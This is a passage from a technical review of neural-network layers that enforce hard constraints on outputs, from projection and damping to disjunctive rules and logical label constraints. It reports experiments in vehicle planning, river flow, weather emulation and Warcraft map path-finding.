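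The damping term ε makes the matrix invertible however many constraints there are, and it lets the output move closer to the boundary of a constraint it already satisfies. Suppose the output must stay within a distance of 2 from the origin and also have y₁ ≥ 1. At (0.5, 0), an undamped step would have to raise y₁ without changing the distance from the origin, which is impossible because both increase in the same direction there. With ε = 0.3, the damped step raises y₁ to 0.72 and moves the output closer to the distance limit.

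Damping also prevents the large jump in the power example. With ε = 1, the output (0.1, 0) moves to (0.1, 0.40), (1.44, 0.74) and (2.04, 1.91), then settles near (2.07, 1.93). But damping slows convergence close to the curve, where each damped step leaves about a tenth of the violation, while an undamped step roughly squares a small error.

The convergence theorem does not require the output to start near the feasible set. It requires three other things:

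- the slope of the squared violation changes at a limited rate, L, and ε is larger than L/2;
- that slope never vanishes at an invalid output;
- the constraints themselves change at a limited rate.

The squared violation then shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step, so it reaches zero only in the limit. These conditions can fail even in simple problems. At (0, 0), both slopes of y₁y₂ are zero, so the update changes nothing and the power stays at 0 watts. The theorem's requirement on ε is also stricter than necessary, since it would require ε above 4 in the power example, where ε = 1 worked.

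Goertzen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle that had to plan ten moves around an obstacle. The problem had 50 outputs, 30 equalities for the vehicle's motion and 50 inequalities. The layer ran 500 iterations. These are the results over 100 starting positions:

| | HardNet++ | DC3 | Soft penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest violation, equations of motion | 0.058 | 0 | 0.209 |
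| Largest violation, command limits | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.109 |
| Largest violation, obstacle | 0.006 | 0.066 | 0.045 |
| Average cost above the solver's | 1.4% | 13.6% | 24.8% |

HardNet++ had the lowest cost and the smallest inequality violations. DC3 satisfied the equations of motion exactly, presumably because each position can be computed directly from the previous one and the command, so completion needs no approximation. Even after 500 iterations, HardNet++ violated those equations by 0.0013 on average, more than the maximum of 0.001 that Grontas and colleagues allowed.

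### Why "or" causes ties and jumps

Constraints in a list must normally all hold, so the feasible set is the overlap of the sets they define, which is convex if each of those sets is. Joining constraints with "or" produces a union, which usually isn't convex. For example, "x ≥ 2 or x ≤ −2" allows two half-lines, each convex, with a gap between them.

By Motzkin's theorem, a closed set in a finite-dimensional space with ordinary straight-line distance must be convex if every point has exactly one nearest member in it. Network outputs have finitely many dimensions, so the theorem applies to them. *Proximinal and Cebysev Sets in Normed Linear Spaces* (2009) credits L. N. H. Bunt with proving it in 1934. Victor Klee asked in 1961 whether it extends to infinite-dimensional spaces of the same kind (Hilbert spaces), and *Applications of Convex Analysis within Mathematics* (2013) gives a positive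 answer only for sets that are also weakly closed.

Every closed feasible set that is not convex therefore has at least one tie, and every tie causes a jump. Suppose two valid points, p and q, are tied as the nearest to a raw output t. If t moves slightly towards p, then p becomes the only nearest point, and likewise for q. Two raw outputs on either side of t can therefore be arbitrarily close together, yet one is projected to p and the other to q.

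The simplest case is an output that must be exactly 0 or 1. Projection sends anything below 0.5 to 0 and anything above it to 1, with a tie at 0.5. Moving the raw output from 0.4999 to 0.5001 therefore changes the projected output from 0 to 1. Away from 0.5, a small change in the raw output has no effect, so the gradient is zero. Under the earlier constraint that an output lie between 0 and 1, the gradient was zero only outside that range. Here it is zero for every example, so gradient descent cannot train the network through the projection.

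### Why no continuous layer can reach both pieces

Replacing the projection with a smoother layer, as Schneider and Kuhn did for convex sets, cannot work if the feasible set has separate pieces and the inputs form a single connected set. Suppose one input should give 0 and another should give 1, and the first is gradually changed into the second. If the network and the layer are both continuous, the final output also changes gradually, so it must pass through 0.5, which is invalid. A continuous network whose outputs are always valid therefore gives the same answer, 0 or 1, for every input. The same argument works for any closed set in separate pieces, because a continuous function maps a connected set of inputs to a connected set of outputs.

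The argument doesn't apply if the inputs fall into separate groups, because a continuous network can then map each group to a different piece. It also doesn't apply to nonconvex sets that are in one piece, such as the set defined by "y₁ ≤ 1 or y₂ ≤ 1". Nearest-point projection onto this set jumps at (1.5, 1.5), which is equally close to (1, 1.5) and (1.5, 1). But subtracting ReLU(min(r₁, r₂) − 1) from both raw outputs, r₁ and r₂, is continuous, always gives a valid result and leaves valid outputs unchanged. It sends (1.5, 1.5) to (1, 1).

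When a constraint set consists of separate pieces, enforcing it requires choosing one piece, which is a discrete choice. Rules over labels, whose values are 0 or 1, always involve such choices. The two methods below handle these choices for outputs that are numbers rather than labels.

### MultiplexNet: one branch for each alternative

Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues (2021), in *MultiplexNet*, first rewrite the constraints as a list of alternatives joined by "or", each of which contains only "and". They then build a separate transformation for each alternative. For "x ≥ 2 or x ≤ −2" and raw output r, the two transformations are

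h₁(r) = g(r) + 2 and h₂(r) = −g(−r) − 2,

where g is a function that is never negative, such as softplus, log(1 + eʳ). A raw output of 1 becomes 3.31 on the first branch and −2.31 on the second. Both are valid, so the rule holds whichever branch the network uses. Neither branch is a projection, however. The first turns a raw output of 3, which was already valid, into 5.05.

A categorical variable selects the branch, with a probability for each one. The training loss is the sum of the branches' losses, each weighted by its branch's probability, plus a term that keeps the probabilities near a preset distribution. The probabilities vary smoothly, so gradients exist and the network can learn which branch suits which example. The discontinuity appears only when the program picks a single branch.

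In one experiment with artificial data, the rules allowed points in eight rectangles, but the data lay in only six, so the network had to learn where in the allowed region the data lay. MultiplexNet's samples all obeyed the rules, as its design guarantees. It also modelled held-out data better than the baselines and learned faster.

The weakness is that the number of branches grows quickly. "(A or B) and (C or D)" becomes four alternatives, and twenty such pairs joined by "and" become about a million, which makes summing over all of them at every training step impractical. Hoernle and colleagues mention sampling and continuous approximations as substitutes, but they used the full sum in their experiments.

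### The disjunctive refinement layer: one variable at a time

Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Beyond the Convexity Assumption*, keep the nearest-point rule and accept the jump. Their layer corrects rows of artificial data from a generative model, a network that turns random numbers into realistic examples. Rules about such data often contain a hidden "or". In a table of house sales, "if the zip code is 98004 or 98005, the price is above $400,000" means that the zip code is neither of those two or the price is above $400,000.

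With a single variable, the layer moves an invalid value to the nearest valid endpoint. Suppose x must be between 1 and 10 but not strictly between 4 and 6. Then 4.9 becomes 4 and 5.1 becomes 6. The value 5 is equally close to both endpoints, and the layer moves it to the upper one.

With several variables, the layer fixes them in a chosen order and never revisits an earlier one. This could lead to a dead end, where no valid value remains for a later variable. To prevent it, the program works backwards before training begins, eliminating the last variable first and deriving the rules that the earlier ones must obey. In the paper's example, x₅ must be at least x₁ and at most x₄, and must also be either at most x₂ or at least x₃. A valid x₅ exists exactly when

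x₁ ≤ x₄, and either x₁ ≤ x₂ or x₃ ≤ x₄.

Suppose the first three values are 5, 4 and 6, and the raw x₄ is 5.5. No x₅ would satisfy the rules with that x₄, so the layer raises x₄ to 6, which makes x₅ = 6 valid.

Stoian and Giunchiglia prove that the result satisfies every rule whenever the rules can all hold at once. They also prove that each variable moves as little as possible given the values already fixed, but the whole row may not be the nearest valid one. Under "y₁ ≤ 1 or y₂ ≤ 1", the raw output (1.5, 5) becomes (1.5, 1) if the layer fixes y₁ first, a move of 4. Fixing y₂ first gives (1, 5), a move of 0.5. The user chooses the order and can put the most important columns first. The number of derived rules can grow very quickly with the number of variables.

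The tests covered five generative models on five real datasets, and no row generated with the new layer broke a rule. Without it, more than half of the rows broke a rule in 13 of the 25 combinations, and in five of those, every row did. An earlier layer that enforced only the linear rules still left more than half of the rows invalid in five combinations.

The usual alternative is to discard invalid rows and generate new ones. On the four datasets where this was possible, generating 1,000 rows this way took 0.37 to 1.54 seconds on average, against 0.10 to 0.22 seconds with the layer. When every row was invalid, discarding produced nothing usable in 24 hours. Classifiers trained on the corrected rows and tested on real data had a higher F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) than classifiers trained on rows from the uncorrected models in 19 of 20 comparisons. They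 scored higher than classifiers trained on rows from the linear layer in 13 of 20.

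## When enforcing a constraint makes predictions more accurate

If the right answer lies in a convex feasible set, projection does more than avoid increasing the error. It brings the output closer by a guaranteed amount. Write r for the raw output, p for its projection and t for the true value. Then

‖p − t‖² ≤ ‖r − t‖² − ‖r − p‖²,

so the squared error falls by at least the squared distance that the output moved.

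### Proof and an example

In the triangle formed by r, p and t, the angle at p is at least 90 degrees. Otherwise a valid point a little way along the segment from p to t would be closer to r than p is. The product (r − p)·(t − p) therefore cannot be positive. The raw error is

‖r − t‖² = ‖r − p‖² + ‖p − t‖² − 2(r − p)·(t − p),

and the last term adds zero or more, which proves the inequality. (The same proof covers probabilities, since the probability simplex is convex.)

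Suppose 10 mm of rain fell on one town and none on another, and a network predicts 10 and 2. If the total must be 10, projection subtracts 1 from each prediction and returns 9 and 1. The squared error falls from 4 to 2, and this drop of 2 equals the squared distance moved. The two sides of the inequality are always equal when all the constraints are linear equalities.

The gain can be tiny when there are many outputs and few constraints. If the errors of n outputs are independent, with mean zero and equal variance, projecting onto k independent equalities removes a fraction k/n of the squared error on average. Projection can remove more when the outputs share an error. For example, if every output is too high by the same amount and the constraint fixes their sum, projection removes the whole error.

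Other enforcement layers don't have this guarantee, and can make a prediction less accurate even when the constraint is true. Rescaling the two towns' predicted rain to a total of 10 gives 8.33 and 1.67, which raises the squared error from 4 to 5.6. Computing the first town's rain as 10 minus the second's gives 8 and 2, for a squared error of 8.

### Non-convex sets can double the error

If the feasible set is not convex, projection can increase the error, but at most to twice its size. The true value t is itself a member of the set, so the nearest member p is no further from r than t is. Going from p to t by way of r therefore takes at most twice the raw error:

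‖p − t‖ ≤ ‖p − r‖ + ‖r − t‖ ≤ 2‖r − t‖.

Projection can increase the squared error by up to a factor of four. Suppose an output must be 0 or 1, the truth is 0, and the raw output is 0.51. Projection returns 1, so the error grows from 0.51 to 1 and the squared error nearly quadruples, from about 0.26 to 1.

### The cost of a false constraint

Both bounds assume that the true value is in the feasible set. Suppose the true value is (0.5, 0.6), but the outputs must sum to 1. The nearest permitted output, (0.45, 0.55), is about 0.07 away from the truth, so every corrected prediction is wrong by at least that much, even if it was perfect before the correction.

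Projection can improve a bad prediction even when the truth doesn't satisfy the constraint. The raw output (0.7, 0.7) is 0.22 from the truth, and its projection, (0.5, 0.5), is 0.1 away. Projection keeps the difference between the two outputs the same and changes their sum to 1, which is 0.1 below the true sum. It therefore helps exactly when the raw sum differs from the true sum by more than 0.1.

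Projecting an output onto a convex set can increase its error by at most d, the distance between the true value t and the set. Projection onto a convex set never moves two points further apart, so the distance between the corrected output and the projection of t is at most the raw error, and the projection of t is d away from t. A slightly false constraint can therefore be worth enforcing on a poor network but not on a good one. Physical systems are useful for testing this because one can measure the true value.

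### A simulated atmosphere

Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2019), in *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems*, ran an early test on data they assumed to obey the constraints exactly. Climate models divide the atmosphere into columns too wide to represent individual clouds, but a neural network can estimate the effects of the missing detail. Their network predicted how clouds and rising air would heat and moisten each column. The data came from a detailed simulation of a planet covered by ocean, with 42 million samples for training and another 42 million for testing.

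Each column had to obey four linear laws, which required conservation of energy, water, and two kinds of radiation. The network predicted all but four of the roughly 200 outputs, and a final layer computed those four from the laws, much as DC3 completes its variables.

The hard constraint did not make the network more accurate overall. The mean squared error was 149 for the unconstrained network, 151 for one with a soft penalty and 152 for one with the hard constraint, against about 290 for a linear regression. The unconstrained network broke the laws more badly than the linear regression did, with an average squared violation of 90 against 28, and the hard constraint cut this to less than a billionth.

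This is consistent with the inequality, because the layer is not a projection. It computes four outputs from the others, so those four take on the others' combined errors, and Beucler and colleagues found systematically larger errors in them. If the errors had been independent, even a projection would have removed less than 2% of the squared error, since there were four equalities and over 200 outputs.

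The constraint did help with the quantity it concerned, the combined heating and moistening term in the energy law. The hard-constrained network was the most accurate at predicting that term, though not its separate parts. Beucler and colleagues also warn that obeying conservation laws does not guarantee good predictions far from the training data, for example in the tropics of a warmer climate.

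### How a law of nature can fail in the data

Water is conserved in every river basin, so the amount that enters minus the amount that leaves equals the change in storage. But a network uses recorded rain and streamflow, which may not balance.

One factor is measurement error. *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2023) uses two records of US rainfall, Daymet and NLDAS, whose long-term totals disagree for the same basins, so at least one must be wrong.

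A water-balance constraint can also leave out terms. Springs and water projects can bring in water from outside the basin, and some water sinks into deep aquifers. If the rain gauges record 900 mm in a year and a spring adds another 100 mm, the river may carry 950 mm, but a model that can release only the recorded rain can't predict more than 900 mm.

The basin boundary can also be wrong. Hydrologists draw a basin as a fixed area on a map, but groundwater may not follow that boundary, and different methods of calculating the area can give different results.

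Most learned weather models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines a physical model with observations. *WIND* (2026) explains that the procedure for merging the two does not strictly conserve mass and energy.

Even a simulation's budget can appear unbalanced when its output is sampled too coarsely in time. Chapman, Schreck and Sha (2026), in *Hard conservation correctors can hide a degrading model when training autoregressive emulators*, checked the global water budget in a year of output from CAM6, a conventional climate model. The rain needed an average correction of only 0.024%, but the correction varied from step to step with a standard deviation of 2.22%. They attribute this variation to the six-hour interval between records, not to a fault in CAM6.

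### River flow: two readings of one experiment

The hydrologist Keith Beven suggested in 2020 that such errors might explain why neural networks predict river flow better than conventional models. A conventional model has to balance the water budget even when the data don't, whereas a network can learn the errors and compensate for them.

Frame and colleagues tested this on 530 American basins. They compared three models:

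- a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads the weather day by day and updates an internal memory;
- a version of the LSTM that conserves mass;
- the Sacramento model, a conventional model that they fitted separately to each basin.

Hoedt and colleagues introduced the mass-conserving version in *MC-LSTM* (2021). Its memory cells hold amounts of water, which the network can move but not create. Each day a softmax divides the new rain among the cells in fractions that sum to 1, another softmax moves stored water between cells, and each cell releases a fraction between 0 and 1. The predicted streamflow is the total released, excluding water from cells that represent losses such as evaporation.

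Frame and colleagues trained both networks on data from 1999 to 2008 and tested all three models on the preceding ten years. They scored them by Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the variance of the observed flow, so a perfect model scores 1. These are the medians over all basins:

| Rainfall record | LSTM | Mass-conserving LSTM | Sacramento model |
|---|---|---|---|
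| Daymet | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| NLDAS | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

One reading, and the conclusion Frame and colleagues draw, is that enforcing mass conservation appears to reduce overall skill. On a second score, the Kling–Gupta efficiency, the plain LSTM scored higher in 323 basins with Daymet rainfall and the mass-conserving one in 208. The plain LSTM's predictions also shared more information with the observed flow under both rainfall records (0.40 against 0.37 with Daymet).

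The other reading is that conservation hardly matters. With Daymet it accounts for 0.01 of the 0.12 gap between the LSTM and the Sacramento model, and with NLDAS it accounts for none. With NLDAS, the mass-conserving network did better than the LSTM in more basins, 282 against 249. So, as Frame and colleagues also conclude, Beven's explanation covers at most a small part of the gap, and the Sacramento model's other assumptions must cause most of it.

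The second reading has better support, since the differences between the two networks in the table are no larger than the statistical uncertainty. Frame and colleagues also regard the measured loss of accuracy as an upper limit on the loss caused by enforcing conservation, because the mass-conserving network may do worse for other reasons.

But the test was probably an easy one for the mass-conserving network. Daymet seems to overstate rainfall in the eastern states, and the network can send surplus water to its loss cells. It can't add missing water, so a record that understated rainfall might have reduced its accuracy more.

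A network may also learn to conserve water without any constraint. In *Toward Routing River Water in Land Surface Models with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024), an ordinary LSTM balanced runoff and river discharge over nine years about as well as the observations and a physical model did.

### Weather models

A learned weather model predicts the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead, then uses that prediction as its next input, so violations of conservation laws can build up. *Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet* (2026) describes STRATA, a model that enforces no conservation law. In a 24-hour STRATA forecast, the global mass of dry air grew by 0.51%, water vapour by 4.82% and energy by 0.76%. The corresponding changes in SCREAM, a physical model, were 0.00%, 0.30% and −0.01%.

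The safest constraint is that rainfall can't be negative. This constraint is convex and every sensible record satisfies it, so replacing negative predictions with zero can only reduce the error. The European weather centre ECMWF reports in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) that its earlier model often predicted negative rain and that building in constraints improved its forecasts.

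In *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes*, Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of the weather model FuXi, one with corrections to global totals and one without. They trained both on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2018 and tested them on 2020 and 2021. After each step, the corrections set negative values to zero, then rescaled moisture to keep the mass of dry air constant, rain to balance the water budget, and temperature to balance the energy budget.

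The corrections reduced the dry-air violation by 80–95%. Rain forecasts also improved, on a score that sorts each place into dry, light rain or heavy rain. Without the corrections, FuXi was about 20% worse than ECMWF's physical forecast over the first two days. With them, it was slightly worse than the physical forecast up to day 3 and 5–7% better than the physical forecast after that. For radiation and surface heat, which the scheme doesn't correct directly, the corrected version was only 0.3–0.5% better than the uncorrected one.

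Sha and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the better rain forecasts. Uncorrected FuXi predicts drizzle in places that stay dry. This makes the global total too high, so the correction scales down all rain, including heavy rain that was predicted correctly. As in the example of the two towns, this rescaling raises the squared error, so training pushes the network to stop predicting the drizzle. If this explanation is right, the benefit comes from what the network learns during training and has little to do with the projection inequality.

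A larger test gives more modest results. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Predictor-Corrector Dependence in Hard-Constrained Climate Emulators*, fine-tuned the climate model ACE2 with and without its physical corrections, using nine random seeds. They forecast four months of 1940 and measured how much the corrections reduced the root-mean-square error:

| Variable | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
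|---|---|---|
| Temperature near the ground | 0.98% | 0.68% |
| Height of the 500 hPa pressure level | 4.80% | 0.87% |
| Precipitation | 2.62% | 0.00% |

The corrections made longer precipitation forecasts worse, by 2.46% over 10 days and 1.75% over 30 days. The original ACE2's training data included the test months, so these are not forecasts of unseen weather.

To check whether the physics mattered, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned other copies with sham corrections, such as the real correction shifted to the wrong longitude. The real correction beat the shams on all three variables. But for the 24-hour height forecast, its advantage over the shams was only about 1%, so most of the 4.80% gain did not depend on making the correction in the right place. For 24-hour precipitation, the shams did worse than no correction.

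Some errors have little to do with conservation. *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators* (2026) reports that moisture constraints alone were not enough for an earlier ACE model to correctly simulate the atmosphere's fast response to quadrupled carbon dioxide.

### How a correction can hide a worsening network

The zero gradient that was harmless for the electricity shares is not always harmless. Chapman and colleagues found a case where a similar blind spot let a network deteriorate. Their climate model multiplies its raw rain field P by whatever factor balances the global water budget. If Q is the required total, the corrected field is

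Q · P / (sum of P).

Halving all the raw rain doubles the correction factor and leaves the corrected field unchanged, so a loss that depends only on the corrected field doesn't penalize errors in the raw total. Over 18 passes through the training data, the error in raw global rainfall grew from −4.0% to −19.8%, and the necessary correction grew from 2.4% to 24.1%. The corrected budget balanced to machine precision throughout, and the corrected total became slightly more accurate. Chapman and colleagues did not show that the corrected forecasts got worse, but they could no longer judge the network by whether the budget balanced. The correction also changes only the global total, so it can't repair errors in where the rain falls.

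They fixed the drift by computing the loss on the raw output and adding a penalty for its imbalance. The necessary correction fell below 1% within one pass. In four short comparison runs, either change alone prevented the drift.

Zhang and colleagues found a related dependence in ACE2, which rescales rain in the same way. They compared networks fine-tuned with and without the corrections, switching the corrections off during forecasts. In a pilot with three seeds, the networks fine-tuned with corrections had a 59.7% larger precipitation error after 24 hours, but a 13.5% smaller one after 10 days. In a separate test with nine seeds, adding a small loss on the raw precipitation turned a 4.9% disadvantage after 72 hours into a 4.4% advantage. With the corrections on, the added loss also lowered the 24-hour forecast error by 0.67%.

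## Enforcing logical rules over a fixed set of labels

When the outputs are labels instead of numbers, the feasible set is a finite list of combinations. In the drawn-shapes example, the rule "if big, then circle" removes six of the 18 combinations, and "if yellow, then circle" removes two more. A program could store the remaining ten in a table and pick the best one for each image.

Tables of allowed combinations soon become impractical. A Sudoku board has 81 cells with nine possible digits each, which makes about 10⁷⁷ combinations before any rule applies. The layers described below therefore work from the rules instead of a table. Most of the computation they need goes into converting the rules into a form that a network can use quickly.

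### Writing out "every" and "some"

These layers need propositional rules, which join yes-or-no statements with "and", "or" and "not". "If big, then circle" is one, because it means "small or circle". A quantified rule, which uses "every" or "some", first has to be converted into a set of propositional rules.

A rule containing "every" is easy to enforce when "every" ranges over the inputs. Giunchiglia and colleagues write "every shark is a fish" with a variable that stands for any image. A classifier handles one image at a time, so for each image the rule reduces to "not labelled shark, or labelled fish".

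If a rule is about several objects in the same output, someone has to list the objects and write the rule out for them, so this only works when the objects can be listed. In Sudoku, "no two cells in the same row, column or box contain the same digit" covers 810 pairs of cells and nine digits, so it becomes 7,290 short rules. "Some cell in this row contains a 7" becomes a single rule with nine alternatives, one for each cell. "An ancestor of an ancestor is an ancestor" involves three people at once, so it has a million instances for 100 people.

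### Semantic probabilistic layers

MultiplexNet's approach to "or" was to build one branch for each alternative. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, estimate that this would take trillions of clauses for their path-finding task. Their own layer starts with a probability for every combination of labels, sets the forbidden ones to zero and divides the rest by their sum:

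p(y) = q(y) · c(y) / Z.

Here q(y) is the network's probability for combination y, c(y) is 1 if y obeys the rules and 0 if not, and Z is the sum of q(y) · c(y) over all combinations.

Suppose a network gives a shape a probability of 0.55 of being big and 0.45 of being small. It also gives 0.2 to circle, 0.7 to square and 0.1 to triangle. If the network treats size and form as independent, the rule "if big, then circle" has this effect:

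| Combination | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Big circle | 0.110 | 0.196 |
| Big square | 0.385 | 0 |
| Big triangle | 0.055 | 0 |
| Small circle | 0.090 | 0.161 |
| Small square | 0.315 | 0.563 |
| Small triangle | 0.045 | 0.080 |

The most probable combination changes from a big square, which is forbidden, to a small square. This is also a projection, with relative entropy as the distance. The feasible set contains every distribution that gives forbidden combinations zero probability, and it is convex even though the labels are discrete. This convexity requires a distribution with one entry for every combination.

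Ahmed and colleagues avoid listing the entries by compiling the rules into a circuit, a graph of sums and products. Take their example rules, "every cat is an animal" and "every dog is an animal". Either the animal label is on and the other two are free, or all three are off. If the labels are independent, then

Z = P(animal) + P(not animal) · P(not cat) · P(not dog).

With probabilities of 0.4 for animal, 0.7 for cat and 0.2 for dog, Z is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.544. The corrected probability of animal is 0.4/0.544, or about 0.74. With 100 kinds of animal instead of two, there would be more than 2¹⁰⁰ allowed combinations, but Z would still be a sum of two products. The network's distribution q can also be a circuit, which lets it represent labels that tend to occur together. If the two circuits split up the labels in compatible ways, computing Z takes time proportional to the product of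 their sizes.

Not all rules compile into a small circuit. For paths on a 12 × 12 map, Ahmed and colleagues give a circuit size of about 10¹⁰.

They tested the layer on two small problems. In one, the network had to find the shortest path between two points on a 4 × 4 grid with some of the connections missing. In the other, it saw how a person ranked six types of sushi and had to predict how that person ranked four more. They compared the layer with a plain network and with two penalties used in training:

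| | Path valid | Path correct | Ranking valid | Ranking correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 7.0% | 5.6% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Penalty for breaking rules | 75.2% | 28.5% | 69.8% | 15.0% |
| Penalty with an entropy term | 91.6% | 30.1% | 96.0% | 18.2% |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | 100% | 37.6% | 100% | 20.8% |

Every output from the layer was a valid ranking, but four out of five were wrong. A random ordering of four items is right about 4% of the time. The plain network got more of the ranking's individual yes-or-no entries right, 75.8% against 72.4%, though Ahmed and colleagues point out that this measure favours networks that predict each label separately.

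On 11 of 12 real classification tasks, with hierarchies of 56 to 4,130 labels, the layer got the whole set of labels right significantly more often than an earlier network, even though the earlier network also obeyed the hierarchy every time. On the eight gene-function tasks, neither method got the whole set right in more than 8% of cases.

### CCN+: clamping the labels in order

*Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (2025) describes CCN+ as a change to a network's output layer that makes the results comply with requirements in propositional logic. CCN+ gives each yes-or-no label an interval and clamps the label's probability to it, moving any value outside the interval to the nearer end. It doesn't need a distribution over combinations of labels.

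For example, suppose a label counts as "yes" above 0.5, and a network gives 0.8 to shark, 0.7 to trout and 0.3 to fish. Since no shark is a trout, trout can be at most 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Since every shark and every trout is a fish, fish must be at least 0.8, the larger of the shark and trout values. The corrected values are 0.8 for shark, 0.2 for trout and 0.8 for fish, so only shark and fish count as "yes".

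The interval for fish depends on the corrected values for shark and trout, so the layer has to correct those first. The order can also change the answer. If the layer corrected trout before shark, trout would stay at 0.7 and shark would drop to 0.3, and the answer would be "trout" and "fish". Giunchiglia and colleagues explain that an earlier version of the method accepted only stratified rules, which roughly means that no label may depend on its own negation.

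CCN+ scales poorly when a variable has many possible values, because it needs a separate yes-or-no label for each one. Colour becomes three labels (yellow or not, red or not, blue or not), with further rules requiring that exactly one of them holds. A variable for the position of a walker on a 30 × 30 map would need up to 900 labels.

### CASPER: making an allowed label the most probable

CASPER, the method of Konathala and colleagues, keeps colour as a single variable with three values. It looks for the closest distribution whose most probable value is allowed:

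minimise ‖z − r‖², where z is a probability distribution and its largest entry belongs to S.

Here r is the network's distribution and S is the set of allowed values. The feasible set has one convex piece for each member of S, so it is convex when S has only one member. When S has several, the layer computes a candidate for each piece and keeps the closest.

In the paper's example, the shape must be yellow, but the network assigns 0.3 to yellow, 0.5 to red and 0.2 to blue. The smallest correction moves probability from red to yellow until yellow is slightly more likely than red. With a margin of 0.01, yellow becomes (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.01)/2 = 0.405 and red becomes 0.395. Blue stays at 0.2 because it was already below yellow.

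In general, if t is the value that has to win and M contains the values that need lowering, then

z_t = (r_t + sum of r_j over M + |M|ε) / (1 + |M|),

where |M| is the number of values in M and ε is the margin. Every value in M ends up at z_t − ε, and the others don't change.

Finding M is awkward because it contains the values that exceed z_t − ε, and z_t depends on M. Sorting the probabilities solves this. CASPER takes a shortcut and lowers every value that exceeds t's value in the raw output, which can be too many. Suppose t is yellow, with probability 0.2, while red has 0.5 and blue has 0.3, and ignore the margin. The exact projection averages yellow and red and returns 0.35 for each, leaving blue at 0.3. The shortcut also includes blue, because 0.3 is more than 0.2, and returns 1/3 for each color. Its result is slightly further from the raw output (a distance of 0.216 instead of 0.212).

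Konathala and colleagues prove that the exact projection and the shortcut both pick the allowed value with the highest raw probability, so deleting the forbidden values and taking the most probable one left would give the same answer. The corrected probabilities still matter for training and for any later program that uses them.

### Compiling the rules

The layer corrects multiple variables one at a time, in an order the user chooses. Before training starts, it eliminates the last variable first and derives rules for the earlier ones, as the disjunctive refinement layer does. These rules prevent a correction from leaving a later variable with no valid value.

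Suppose the rules are "if big, then circle" and "if red, then square", and form comes last. A network that has already settled on "big" and "red" has no valid form left. Written with "or", the two rules are

- the form is a circle, or the size is small;
- the form is a square, or the colour is not red.

No form is both a circle and a square, so the size must be small, the colour must not be red, or both. This derived rule does not mention form, so the layer can apply it while choosing size and colour. The compiler then eliminates the remaining variables in the same way, which guarantees that the final answer obeys the original rules. If no combination satisfies the rules, the compiler reports this.

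Compilation happens only once, but it can take very long. Konathala and colleagues bound the time by a multiple of

(r + n) · k^(w+1),

where r is now the number of rules, n is the number of variables, k is the largest number of values of any variable, and w is a number they call the conflict width. To find w, draw a line between every two variables that share a rule. Then go through the variables from last to first, and each time connect all the earlier neighbours of the current variable to each other. The conflict width is the largest number of earlier neighbours that any variable has.

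The width w depends on the order. In the last example, form shares one rule with size and another with colour. If form comes last, it has two earlier neighbours, so w = 2. If form comes first, size and colour each have only one earlier neighbour, so w = 1.

Each extra unit of width multiplies the bound by k. With ten values per variable, increasing the width from 1 to 6 makes the bound 100,000 times as large. A better algorithm can't remove the difficulty in general, because the compiler also checks whether all the rules can hold together. That problem is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case.

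### Why the order can change the answer

CASPER always picks the most probable allowed value for the current variable, without considering how that choice limits later ones. In the earlier example with sizes and forms, if size comes first, CASPER picks "big", which has probability 0.55. The form must then be a circle, which has a probability of only 0.2. If form comes first, CASPER picks "square", which has probability 0.7, and the size must then be small, which has probability 0.45.

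Both answers are valid, but a small square is the better choice. The semantic probabilistic layer gives it a probability of 0.563, against 0.196 for a big circle. It is also much closer to the raw output, since making "small" win moves the size distribution by only 0.07, while making "circle" win moves the form distribution by 0.35. Every order guarantees an answer that obeys the rules, but the choice of order may affect accuracy.

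### Finding paths on a map

Konathala and colleagues' largest logical problem uses maps from the computer game Warcraft II. The network receives an image of the terrain and must predict the path with the lowest total weight from the top left corner to the bottom right. Each grass square on the path adds 0.8 to the total, and each water square adds 9.2. A path is valid if it is connected, stays on the map and reaches the bottom right corner.

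Konathala and colleagues describe the path as a sequence of positions, where each position must be next to the previous one. This keeps the conflict width at 1 for any grid, whereas the obvious rules, which connect each square to its neighbours on the map, have a width that grows with the size of the grid. They leave out a rule against visiting a square twice, because it would connect every pair of positions, and cut any loops from the finished path.

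Even with this description, compiling the rules for a 30 × 30 grid took 32 hours. Removing positions that no path could occupy at a given step, for instance because they were too far from the start, cut this to 16 minutes, but 379,315 rules remained. Much of the work here went into stating the constraint in a way the compiler could handle, although the paper lists as an advantage of CASPER that it needs no problem-specific engineering beyond stating the constraint.

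The experiments used 10,000 maps for training and 1,000 for testing, with a limit of 5 seconds per training example. The table gives averages over five runs. In this task, Scallop, DeepSoftLog and CTSketch use the rules only as a training signal, so they don't guarantee valid paths.

| Method | 12 × 12 valid | 12 × 12 optimal | 30 × 30 valid | 30 × 30 optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 62.5% | 59.7% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
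| Scallop | 66.1% | 63.6% | timed out | timed out |
| DeepSoftLog | 68.3% | 65.1% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| CTSketch | 62.8% | 60.4% | 6.1% | 5.1% |
| CCN+ | 100% | 74.2% | timed out | timed out |
| CASPER | 100% | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% |
| CASPER, only at inference | 100% | 78.3% | 100% | 11.5% |
| CASPER, only in training | 60.5% | 57.8% | 9.4% | 5.7% |
| CASPER, without distance penalty | 100% | 77.5% | 100% | 11.0% |

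On the small grid, CCN+ took 203 seconds per pass through the training data and used 9.9 GB of memory, while CASPER took 12 seconds and used 0.7 GB.

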